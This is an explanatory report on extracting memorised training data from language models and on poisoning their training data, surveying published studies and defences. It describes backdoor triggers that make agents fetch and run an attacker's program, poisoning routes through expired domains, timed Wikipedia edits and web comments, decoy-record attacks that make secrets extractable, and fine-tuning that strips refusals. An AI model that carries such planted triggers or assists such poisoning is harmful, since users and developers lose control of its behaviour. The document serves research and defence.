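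Model size does not fully explain how much a model memorises. *Shared Path* (2025), which tested models in many languages, found that longer prompts exposed more memorisation but that the largest of its mT5 models memorised less than expected. Llama 3.1 70B also memorised much more of *Harry Potter* than Llama 1 65B did, although the two are similar in size. Longer training may be part of the reason, since Nasr and colleagues found that models trained for longer on more text leaked more of it. Developers often train a small model for longer than would be most efficient because it is cheaper to run than a larger one, but the extra training may also make it leak more.

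### Personal data

Personal data is usually harder to extract than a famous novel because it appears less often in the training data, but a single leaked line can do harm. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues argued that leaking even public information can be harmful. One person whose details GPT-2 reproduced had posted them as contact information for a software project, and a chatbot that gives them to a stranger uses them for a different purpose.

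A model can leak details in a language other than the one it learned them in. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) collected English web text that contained thousands of email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles. They translated the 200 tokens before each one into French, German, Italian and Spanish, then checked whether small open-weight models would complete the translated text with the right details. Details that leaked in English often leaked in the other languages too, especially from models with better multilingual abilities. Paraphrasing the text sharply reduced success, even in English, so an attacker still needs something close to the original wording. But a developer who tests for leaks only in English could miss some.

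Fine-tuned assistants pose a more immediate risk to businesses, because their training data may consist of customer records. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies bots that take bookings. During a conversation, the bot writes a structured record of the customer's request, such as the restaurant, time, party size and phone number. The attacker prompts the bot to write these records without any conversation, limits the output to fields the service uses, and ranks the results by how likely they are to be real.

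When the attacker had no prior information, up to 67% of the top-ranked individual details came from the training data, but at most 26% of complete records did. When the attacker already knew part of a record, the best results were 100% for individual details and more than 70% for complete records. The attack needs token probabilities, which a public booking service would rarely reveal. The training method made extraction easier because each turn of a conversation repeated most of the record from the turn before. Training on each conversation as a whole would remove much of that repetition.

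### Poisoning that makes a secret extractable

An attacker who can add to the training data may be able to make a model memorise someone else's secret. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on records whose format the attacker knows, such as an employee file that contains a Social Security number. The attacker doesn't know the real number, and adds decoy records with the same wording and random numbers.

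If the attacker controls the training process, they can make it minimise

total loss = Σ loss(ordinary records) − α × Σ loss(decoys)

The loss is low when the model assigns a record high probability, and α sets the strength of the attack. Training raises the probability of the ordinary records, including the one with the real number, and the minus sign makes it lower the probability of the decoys. The model therefore learns the real number as an exception among similar numbers. In the researchers' tests, the probability of generating the secret rose from between 1% and 4% to between 70% and 92%, and the attack extracted up to 100% of the secrets from language models.

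Most attackers can only contribute data, so the researchers designed a version for them that puts a short run of specially chosen tokens in front of each decoy. When the victim trains normally on these records, the effect on the weights resembles that of the minus sign in the formula. This version extracted up to 86% of secrets. The attacker needs a similar model on which to choose the tokens and must know how the private records are worded. This attack is more demanding than asking a chatbot to recite a novel, but it does not rely on the secret appearing many times in the training data.

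Differentially private training stopped the models from generating the secrets. The researchers then found another way to recover them. They listed possible numbers and used the model's token probabilities to score each candidate, c:

score(c) = (average loss of slight variants of c − loss of c) / loss of c

Suppose one candidate has a loss of 4 and its variants average 6, while another has a loss of 5 and its variants average 5.2. Their scores are 0.5 and 0.04, so the first is much more likely to be the secret. The attack worked at privacy settings that left the model accurate enough to use. Al Mamun and colleagues found that adding enough noise to prevent it also badly damaged the model. This is consistent with the mathematics of differential privacy, which only limits how much one record can affect the model and allows a larger effect if the developer chooses a looser limit. An API that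 hides token probabilities would block this form of the attack, as would having too many candidates to test.

### Defences against extraction

Removing duplicates from the training data is the easiest defence. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) cites work in which this reduced memorisation by up to ten times and improved the models. But when Nasr and colleagues compared ordinary Pythia models with versions trained on deduplicated data, they recovered slightly more distinct training text from the deduplicated versions. Removing duplicate documents can leave repeated text behind, such as a passage that hundreds of different documents quote or a phone number that one page repeats. GPT-2 still memorised some text, although OpenAI had removed duplicate documents from its training data.

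Developers can also delete personal details before training, but Nazare and colleagues note that the available tools work poorly on huge, messy collections. Methods for removing a fact after training, like English-only leak tests, can miss other languages. The same paper cites work in which a fact deleted in English survived in Spanish or Chinese.

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee covers whatever the developer treats as one record, so it may not protect an address that appears in fifty separate support chats. Differential privacy also reduces accuracy, as Noor and colleagues found with small models. That loss is easier to accept when a company fine-tunes a narrow assistant on private records than when a developer trains a general model on the web.

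Output filters block copied text as the model produces it, without changing the weights. They probably stop casual copying, and Gemini's filter lowered some of the model's scores in the fine-tuning study. But a filter can only block text it recognises, and *Language Model Behavior* reports that a model prevented from producing exact copies becomes more likely to produce slightly altered ones. A filter for private data would also need some record of the data it protects.

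A company that fine-tunes on customer records can avoid most of the extraction risk by keeping names, addresses and phone numbers out of the training data and having the assistant look them up when it needs them. The assistant then needs access controls, but the company can delete a database entry far more reliably than something a model has memorised.

### What is at stake in court

Extraction matters in copyright cases because a model's output may be an unlawful copy of a work, and the model itself may count as a copy if its weights encode the work. The second possibility is more serious for developers because every download of an open-weight model could then distribute another copy. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work.

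In 2025, two US courts found that training a model on copyrighted books can be fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the authors who sued had not shown in either case that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Liu and colleagues argue that such evidence could change the outcome. A US court that approved Google's searchable database of scanned books relied partly on Google's strong security against copying of the full text, and a model that reproduces a novel after routine fine-tuning looks less secure.

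Cooper and colleagues also see difficulties for authors. Someone who runs thousands of prompts to extract a book bears some of the responsibility, and there are easier ways to pirate one. Memorisation also varies so much between books that a single lawsuit on behalf of all authors may not work.

The German music rights society GEMA won most of its case against OpenAI in a Munich court on 11 November 2025. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of well-known German song lyrics in response to simple queries, so the case did not depend on a jailbreak. The court found that both the outputs and the lyrics memorised in the model were infringing copies. EU law lets companies copy works to analyse text and data, but De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the court did not extend this exception to memorisation. According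 to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics of nine songs, disclose related revenue and pay damages. A British court reached a different result that month in a case about an image generator, because it found that the model did not store its training data.

The judgment is not final because OpenAI appealed. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* listed the dispute as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich in July 2026. The lower court also pointed to a Hungarian case, C-250/25. The European Audiovisual Observatory expected the EU's Court of Justice to clarify some of the same questions in that case.

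## How poisoned text gets into training data

Data poisoning plants examples in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Much of that data comes from the public web, so almost anyone can write something that might end up in it. The text gets in only if a crawler collects the page and the page passes the filters, which discard most of the collected pages.

### Poison, mistakes and propaganda

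Text is poisoned when someone plants it to change what a model learns. A forum user who misremembers which kettle caught fire and a rival manufacturer who lies about it may leave the same sentence in the training data. The model would learn the same thing from both, but only the manufacturer's post is poisoning if it was written to influence the model. Intent matters for defence because an attacker, unlike someone who made an honest mistake, can reword the lie to get it past a filter and post it on thousands of pages.

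Propaganda aimed at people can also end up in training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues note in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that poisoners and propagandists can spread text with the same tools, such as automated accounts. But a poisoner may choose different sites and wording, because the text is meant for a crawler to collect. Even a comment on a page that nobody visits, which would be useless as propaganda, could poison the data.

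Poisoning creates a backdoor only when the planted behaviour depends on a trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses "data poisoning" only for attacks that don't change the training procedure, and "model poisoning" for attacks in which someone tampers with the procedure and gives the victim a finished model.

### Points of entry

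| Point of entry | Who could reach it | What they could plant |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who can post a comment, edit a wiki or buy a domain | Text for pretraining |
| Hired annotators | Staff and contractors who write example answers | Bad examples for fine-tuning |
| Human feedback | People paid to compare answers, and users if the developer trains on their ratings | Ratings that reward the wrong behaviour |
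| Fine-tuning services | The customer who uploads the data, and anyone whose text the customer includes | At the appliance shop, fake complaints in the support chats |
| Shared datasets and models | Anyone with an account on a site that hosts them | A dataset with planted examples, or a model that is already poisoned |

More people can plant text on the web than through any other route, but that text is a tiny part of an enormous collection and may never reach the model. An annotator contributes to a much smaller dataset, but the developer knows who the annotators are and can check their work.

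Poisoning shared files takes little money or skill. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100. An attacker would still have to persuade people to download the altered copy. Hugging Face, the best-known hosting site, offers more than 100,000 public datasets, according to Fendley and colleagues, so users can't inspect them all closely.

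### Expired domains and timed edits

Some datasets of captioned images contain only the captions and the images' web addresses, partly because the images would be expensive to store and might be under copyright. Anyone who trains on such a dataset has to download the images later. If a domain has expired in the meantime, an attacker can buy it and put different images at the same addresses.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten of these datasets and found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. These datasets are used to train models that connect images with text, so the results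 do not show what it would cost to poison a language model trained only on text.

A dataset's publisher can prevent the attack by including a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. Six of the datasets now include hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download tool. Three datasets published after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. However, websites often resize or re-encode their images for harmless reasons, and a strict check rejects those images too. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online, 1.8 million no longer matched their original hashes and would have been discarded.

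The second attack uses Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a snapshot keeps any bad edit that was live when the software copied the page. At the time of the study, the English snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore estimate when the software would reach article i:

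tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ′ − t₀′)

Here t₀ is the start time of the current snapshot, and primes mark the corresponding times for the previous snapshot. If the previous snapshot reached an article nine hours after it began, the current one should reach it after about nine hours too. These predictions were usually accurate to within about 30 minutes, and roughly 35% of reversions took longer than 30 minutes.

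Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the maximum was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and in practice Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would keep an attacker well below these rates.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" recommends two ways to stop attackers from timing bad edits to land just before Wikipedia's articles are copied into a snapshot: copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. On English Wikipedia, allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

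Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018, but it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining dataset. Most of the other documents in Dolma 3 come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

### HALFLIFE and the comment section

Many of those pages let strangers post comments. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how often a planted comment would reach the training data. It multiplies three probabilities:

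P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. When they ran the software that developers use to separate a page's text from its menus and other clutter, 71.9% of the planted comments remained in the extracted text.

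The third probability comes from the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules about features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages. The checks for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Multiplying the three rates gives 5.5%.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to install a backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13% per page, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get that many into the training data. Only 3.4% of those pages accept comments, so the attacker's software would only need to post about 6,500 comments and could skip the other pages. In a separate sample of pages with comment systems, about 23% allowed posting without an account. An attacker who used only those would have to search more than 800,000 pages to find enough places to post.

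The researchers simulated the injections to avoid harming real sites. They tested automated comments on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, and its default settings let the comments through. Real sites may have spam filters or moderators that can't be seen in a stored page, so 0.13% could be too high. The sample also came from pages that Common Crawl had already visited, and a comment posted today can enter training data only if a crawler returns while the comment is still there. Commercial developers may use different crawlers and filters.

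An attacker might do better than 0.13% by choosing pages carefully, since the choice of page probably matters more than the wording of the comment. The filters score whole pages, so a false comment is more likely to get through under a well-written article. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned versions. Having GPT-4.1 rewrite failed comments over several rounds did not significantly improve survival.

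The 190,000-page estimate is a better guide to the threat than the figure of 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% would exceed Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but an attacker could poison that much only by trying every page in the archive.

HALFLIFE also ruled out advertising, which had looked like a promising route because advertisers pay to put their own words on other people's pages, often without the site owner seeing them first. Common Crawl saves a page before its scripts run, when most advertising slots are empty. HALFLIFE found no text adverts in more than a million slots. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most adverts appeared in separate frames that the text extractor could not read, and none of the text it did recover came from an advertiser.

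### Deliberate poisoning in the wild

Poison Fountain is a web service meant to poison AI models by generating faulty text and code for AI crawlers to collect. Website owners can take part by sending visiting crawlers to the service. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that its organisers regard AI as a threat to humanity and want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

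Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched Common Crawl for its output and found 14 different documents collected between January and June 2026. They found another 550 from two tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. One page from a tarpit called Nepenthes had reached FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. Nepenthes mainly wastes crawlers' time, so the nonsense text it generates is only loosely poison.

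The developers of these tools ran all three sites that the documents came from. There is no sign yet that other websites have spread much Poison Fountain text, although another tool can upload its code to GitHub automatically. FineWeb's crawls ended in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so that dataset can't be used to check whether the service's output gets through. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this material, and nobody has shown that it changed a commercial model.

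Carlini and colleagues checked two image datasets for attacks made through expired domains. The only suspicious domain they found belonged to a reseller that had replaced the images with an advertisement.

Other reported cases probably did not involve training. *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating technology reporters and saw leading chatbots repeat it within 24 hours. The chatbots had almost certainly found the page in a web search. Web search also likely explains a case in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), in which an AI search summary stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

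### Filtering and rewriting as defences

Developers' usual filters screen for badly formed text, so well-formed poison can pass them. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found errors, such as reversed logic, in 66.5% of the files. Yet 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed the filters used to build StarCoder2's training data, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

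Less of the service's prose survived, between 0.1% and 50.8% depending on the filters. But most of the rejected text failed a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, and genuine technical documentation broke that rule even more often. When the researchers imitated one tarpit's pages, 91.9% of the imitations passed FineWeb's filters if the paragraphs ended with full stops, and 16.4% passed if they did not.

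Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poisoned text. They planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
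| A claim that one product or company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The answer | 70.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and the characters | 1.2% |
| A repeat of the question after a trigger | The repeated wording | 1.0% |

Paraphrasing training text works well against poison that depends on exact or strange wording, including backdoors triggered by a nonsense word. It works much less well against a false claim in plain English, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. To remove the claim, a filter would have to recognise that it was false. That is especially hard for opinions, such as a claim that one aircraft maker is better than its rival.

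Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for closer inspection, but filters have struggled there too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones. Most of the filters tested caught none of the poison, and the best missed more than half. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tried removing the half of the training examples that the model found hardest to predict, on the theory that the poison would be among them. This removed 48% of the poison, about as much as deleting half the examples at random would have. The poison consisted of refusals, which were probably easy to predict for a model that had already learned to refuse.

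Poisoned text may be hardest to filter when it contains no suspicious statements. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love the United Kingdom while it wrote short answers to ordinary requests. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the country or showed detectable affection for it. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still became more likely to name the UK as their favourite country. The effect survived paraphrasing and a filter built with exact knowledge of how the attack worked.

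This attack would be difficult to carry out through web comments. Most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, and success depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of examples. The attack is a more realistic danger for a company that fine-tunes on a dataset from a stranger.

A document's source may be a better sign of poisoning than its wording. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or treating them with more suspicion than the main text of a page. Removing all comments would discard useful material, such as corrections and answers to readers' questions. Developers could also compare successive crawls and flag pages where new comments have appeared. For services like Poison Fountain, Zhang and colleagues suggest using the addresses that supporters post on Reddit. A developer can refuse everything from a known address. A list of known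 poisoned documents would not catch the next one, because the service generates new text for every request.

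## How much poisoned data is needed and what it can change

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data in their pretraining experiments. That assumption would make large models safer, because developers train them on more text. Poisoning 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset would take about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that HALFLIFE estimated for comments, an attacker would have to try about 120 million web pages to get that many included. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger dataset only gives the attacker more places to plant them.

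### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the best ratio for a given computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

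Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

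The poisoned share of the largest training run was tiny:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model, more than 20 times their share for the larger model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The backdoor also appeared after models of every size had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

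Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text they are trained on. This can't be the whole explanation, because changing the amount of clean data also made little difference to models of the same size. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it probably does little to make the model unlearn what follows the trigger.

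### Density, order and later training

Souly and colleagues ran experiments that needed less compute to see what else affected the attack. They resumed training Pythia 6.9B from saved copies and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. A model trains on text in batches and adjusts its weights after each one. The researchers varied how often a batch contained poison and whether the poison made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch.

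The number of poisoned examples again mattered most. But the model needed more of them when they were concentrated in a few batches, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates to the model. An attacker whose documents are scattered through the dataset would not have this problem.

The model learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches, whether these came a quarter of the way through pretraining or almost at the end. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to explain why.

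Fine-tuning followed a similar pattern. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched language more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights, had a much larger effect than dataset size. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success to almost zero. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore nearly constant across dataset sizes only for a given attack and training method.

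### From gibberish to harmful commands

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out two limits of the 250-document result. Writing gibberish is much simpler than secretly sending out a user's data, and the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Another limit is that Souly and colleagues tested the 72 models after pretraining but before the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

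Later training may remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues taught their language-switching models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. This cut the attack's success rate to almost zero on Pythia. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples cut it to below 30%. But this training targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a real developer might not know what to target.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor meant to cause a much more harmful behaviour, in which an agent downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as a success if any attempt included the malicious command.

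| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary file path containing a certain company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string in text that the agent reads | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The ordinary path is the more worrying trigger because a user might type it without the attacker's help. The attack also worked with paths that were not in the poisoned documents. It was more successful on larger models, although all three sizes were trained on the same amount of data. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but that is a long extrapolation from 4 billion parameters.

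The most effective poison was ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software fix, stating that the trigger called for the command. On the largest model, sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger worked on only 3.2% of tasks with the ordinary path. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites behavior learned from sample conversations but doesn't correct a false claim the model has learned about what a situation requires.

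The results in the table came from training with about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training tokens. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of tasks, compared with 20.0% in a matching run with the full amount. These 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. A similar amount of poisoned text therefore reliably produced gibberish in a base model but rarely produced a harmful action in a finished agent.

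The two studies differ too much to show whether the harder behaviour or the later training explains the gap. The 1.4% also comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues did not test small amounts of poison with the more effective trigger. But 250 documents is clearly not the threshold for every kind of attack.

### Changing a model's opinions

Poison can also work without a trigger. In belief manipulation, the attacker tries to make a model favour a claim whenever its subject comes up. Graf and colleagues wrote short questions and answers that praised one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and mixed them into the pretraining data. They then gave the model pairs of statements that were identical except for swapped brand names, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the one favouring the attacker's brand.

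The table shows how many percentage points higher this figure was than for a clean model. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a base model to follow requests.

| Model size | Poisoned share of tokens | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |
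| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |

Before instruction tuning, the results fit the idea that the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the training data. The smallest model, at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model, at a rate of 0.001%, was trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points. Graf and colleagues did not design the experiment to test this, so the comparison is only suggestive.

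Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. When the planted text had no question and answer labels, and so looked more like an ordinary comment, the two largest models kept almost none of their shift. The test used only 20 pairs of statements for each pair of brands, so shifts of a point or two may be noise.

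Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping more of the backdoor. One possible reason is that instruction-tuning data contains many ordinary answers, which can change how a model talks about brands, but no examples of the backdoor's trigger. If so, a company trying to make a model praise its products would have a harder task than an attacker with a secret phrase. But 1.3 billion parameters is small, so the two trends may not hold for commercial models.

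### A power law for general damage

Some poisoners only want to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage in models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. Their poisoned examples contained a trigger followed by random text or an unexpected switch to French, but they tested the models on clean text. They found that the damage approximately followed a power law:

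Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity over a clean model, ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, C is a constant, and a is the exponent. The fitted exponent was not a whole number, which is surprising because the simplest theory predicts 2.

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and training on clean data brings it to the best value, zero. Near that point, the loss is shaped like the bottom of a bowl, so moving the weight by θ raises the loss by ½kθ², where k measures how steep the bowl is. A small share of poison moves the weight in proportion to ε, say by mε. The damage is then

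½k(mε)² = ½km²ε²

Doubling the poison would therefore quadruple the damage. If training stopped before the weight reached the minimum, some of the damage could be proportional to ε, which would give an exponent of 1. But as long as everything changes smoothly with ε, only whole-number powers can appear. A true exponent of 1.5 would mean that some part of the process does not change smoothly with ε.

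Halder and colleagues propose that the cause is the large number of rare patterns in language, which models learn slowly. Longer training lets a model learn more of these patterns but also gives the poison more influence over parts of the model that the clean data barely constrain. The point at which these effects balance depends on the amount of poison, and this can produce a fractional exponent. The researchers proved this for a simplified mathematical model. Applying it to language models requires further assumptions, including one about how long training lasts.

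The exponent determines how much filtering the training data helps. If a filter removes 90% of the poison, the damage falls 100-fold with an exponent of 2, but only about 32-fold with an exponent of 1.5. Halder and colleagues' fitted exponent changed with model size and training time, so developers can't yet use it to predict the damage to a particular commercial model. They also used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, and warn that the law may not hold at very low rates. Still, damage that grows with the poisoned share makes sabotage harder for people trying to degrade models, such as the organisers of Poison Fountain. A few hundred bad documents might plant a backdoor but would probably have little effect on a large model's general quality.

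### Undoing refusal training

An attacker who can fine-tune a model needs far less data, because the model may already have the dangerous knowledge and only need to stop refusing. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned several small open-weight models on ten harmful examples. Afterwards, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 72% to 79% of the time across three sets of harmful requests.

Refusals can also weaken by accident. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models that a provider fine-tunes on a customer's harmless data. In 84 of 138 cases, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. The model's internal values still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so the model could apparently still detect harmful requests even though it had become less likely to refuse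 them.

An attacker can use training examples that a company would have little reason to reject. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) takes harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses and pairs them with harmless answers. Training on these pairs teaches the model to comply instead of refusing, and under some conditions this carries over to harmful requests. The paper also cites an attack by Halawi and colleagues that encodes harmful requests and answers so that each example looks innocent. Checking examples one at a time could miss both attacks.

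A customer who deliberately uploads disguised examples to a company's fine-tuning service is poisoning the model if the company is considered the victim. This fits the definition of data poisoning that Fendley and colleagues use, since the company runs the training and its safety rules are the target. Wang and Luan list malicious data poisoning and abuse of fine-tuning services separately, but classify both as harmful fine-tuning.

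It makes more sense to call it misuse when someone downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals for private use, because they deceive nobody. It becomes model poisoning if they then pass the altered model off as safe. At the appliance shop, a contractor who slipped ten harmful examples into the support chats would clearly be poisoning the assistant. If the shop's own harmless chats weakened the assistant's refusals, it would be unsafe even though nobody had poisoned it. The shop should therefore test refusals after any fine-tuning, even when it trusts everyone who supplied the data.

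### Poison that looks clean

Poisoned examples can be entirely correct. In a "clean-label" attack, a human checker would agree with the answer in every poisoned example. Poisoned examples are hardest to spot when their text has no visible connection to the behaviour it teaches.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect of this kind, called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains, they told a teacher model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the lists. The student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, although its training data contained only numbers. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B.

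Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to start from the same weights. This suggests that the lists carry patterns specific to one model rather than a hidden message that any reader could decode. This requirement also limits the attack, because the attacker needs access to the model the victim will fine-tune or to a closely related one.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) later found the effect in ordinary prose. A teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased existing text, and the researchers kept only faithful paraphrases. Training on paraphrases of unrelated text raised the student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points. When the text contradicted the teacher's preference, the increase was still 18.1 points, so removing text that praises dolphins would not have prevented this. Draganov and colleagues built on the same effect to pass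 on a fondness for the United Kingdom through filtered answers.

Researchers still disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, the risk would be much higher for companies that use LoRA than for developers who train all of a model's weights.

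Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can make such poison stronger. They told a teacher model based on Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers for requests that mentioned a particular first name. A student model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists from the ordinary model, for requests with other names or none, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never when it didn't.

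Longer training does not explain the result, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of replies.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model, in which two features of a request can each contribute to the German answers:

tendency to answer in German = w_task × (number task) + w_name × (name)

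Each feature is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The poisoned examples always contain both, so training on them only pushes the sum w_task + w_name towards 1. Training tends to put most of the weight on the task, so the student behaves normally when someone mentions the name in an ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the name and come from a model that was not told to use German. They push w_task towards 0, so w_name has to rise towards 1.

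Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier after training all of its weights, so it is not limited to number lists or to LoRA. Clean data was not always necessary, since another model, Gemma 3 4B, learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists alone. The poisoning also required some minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data the researchers added.

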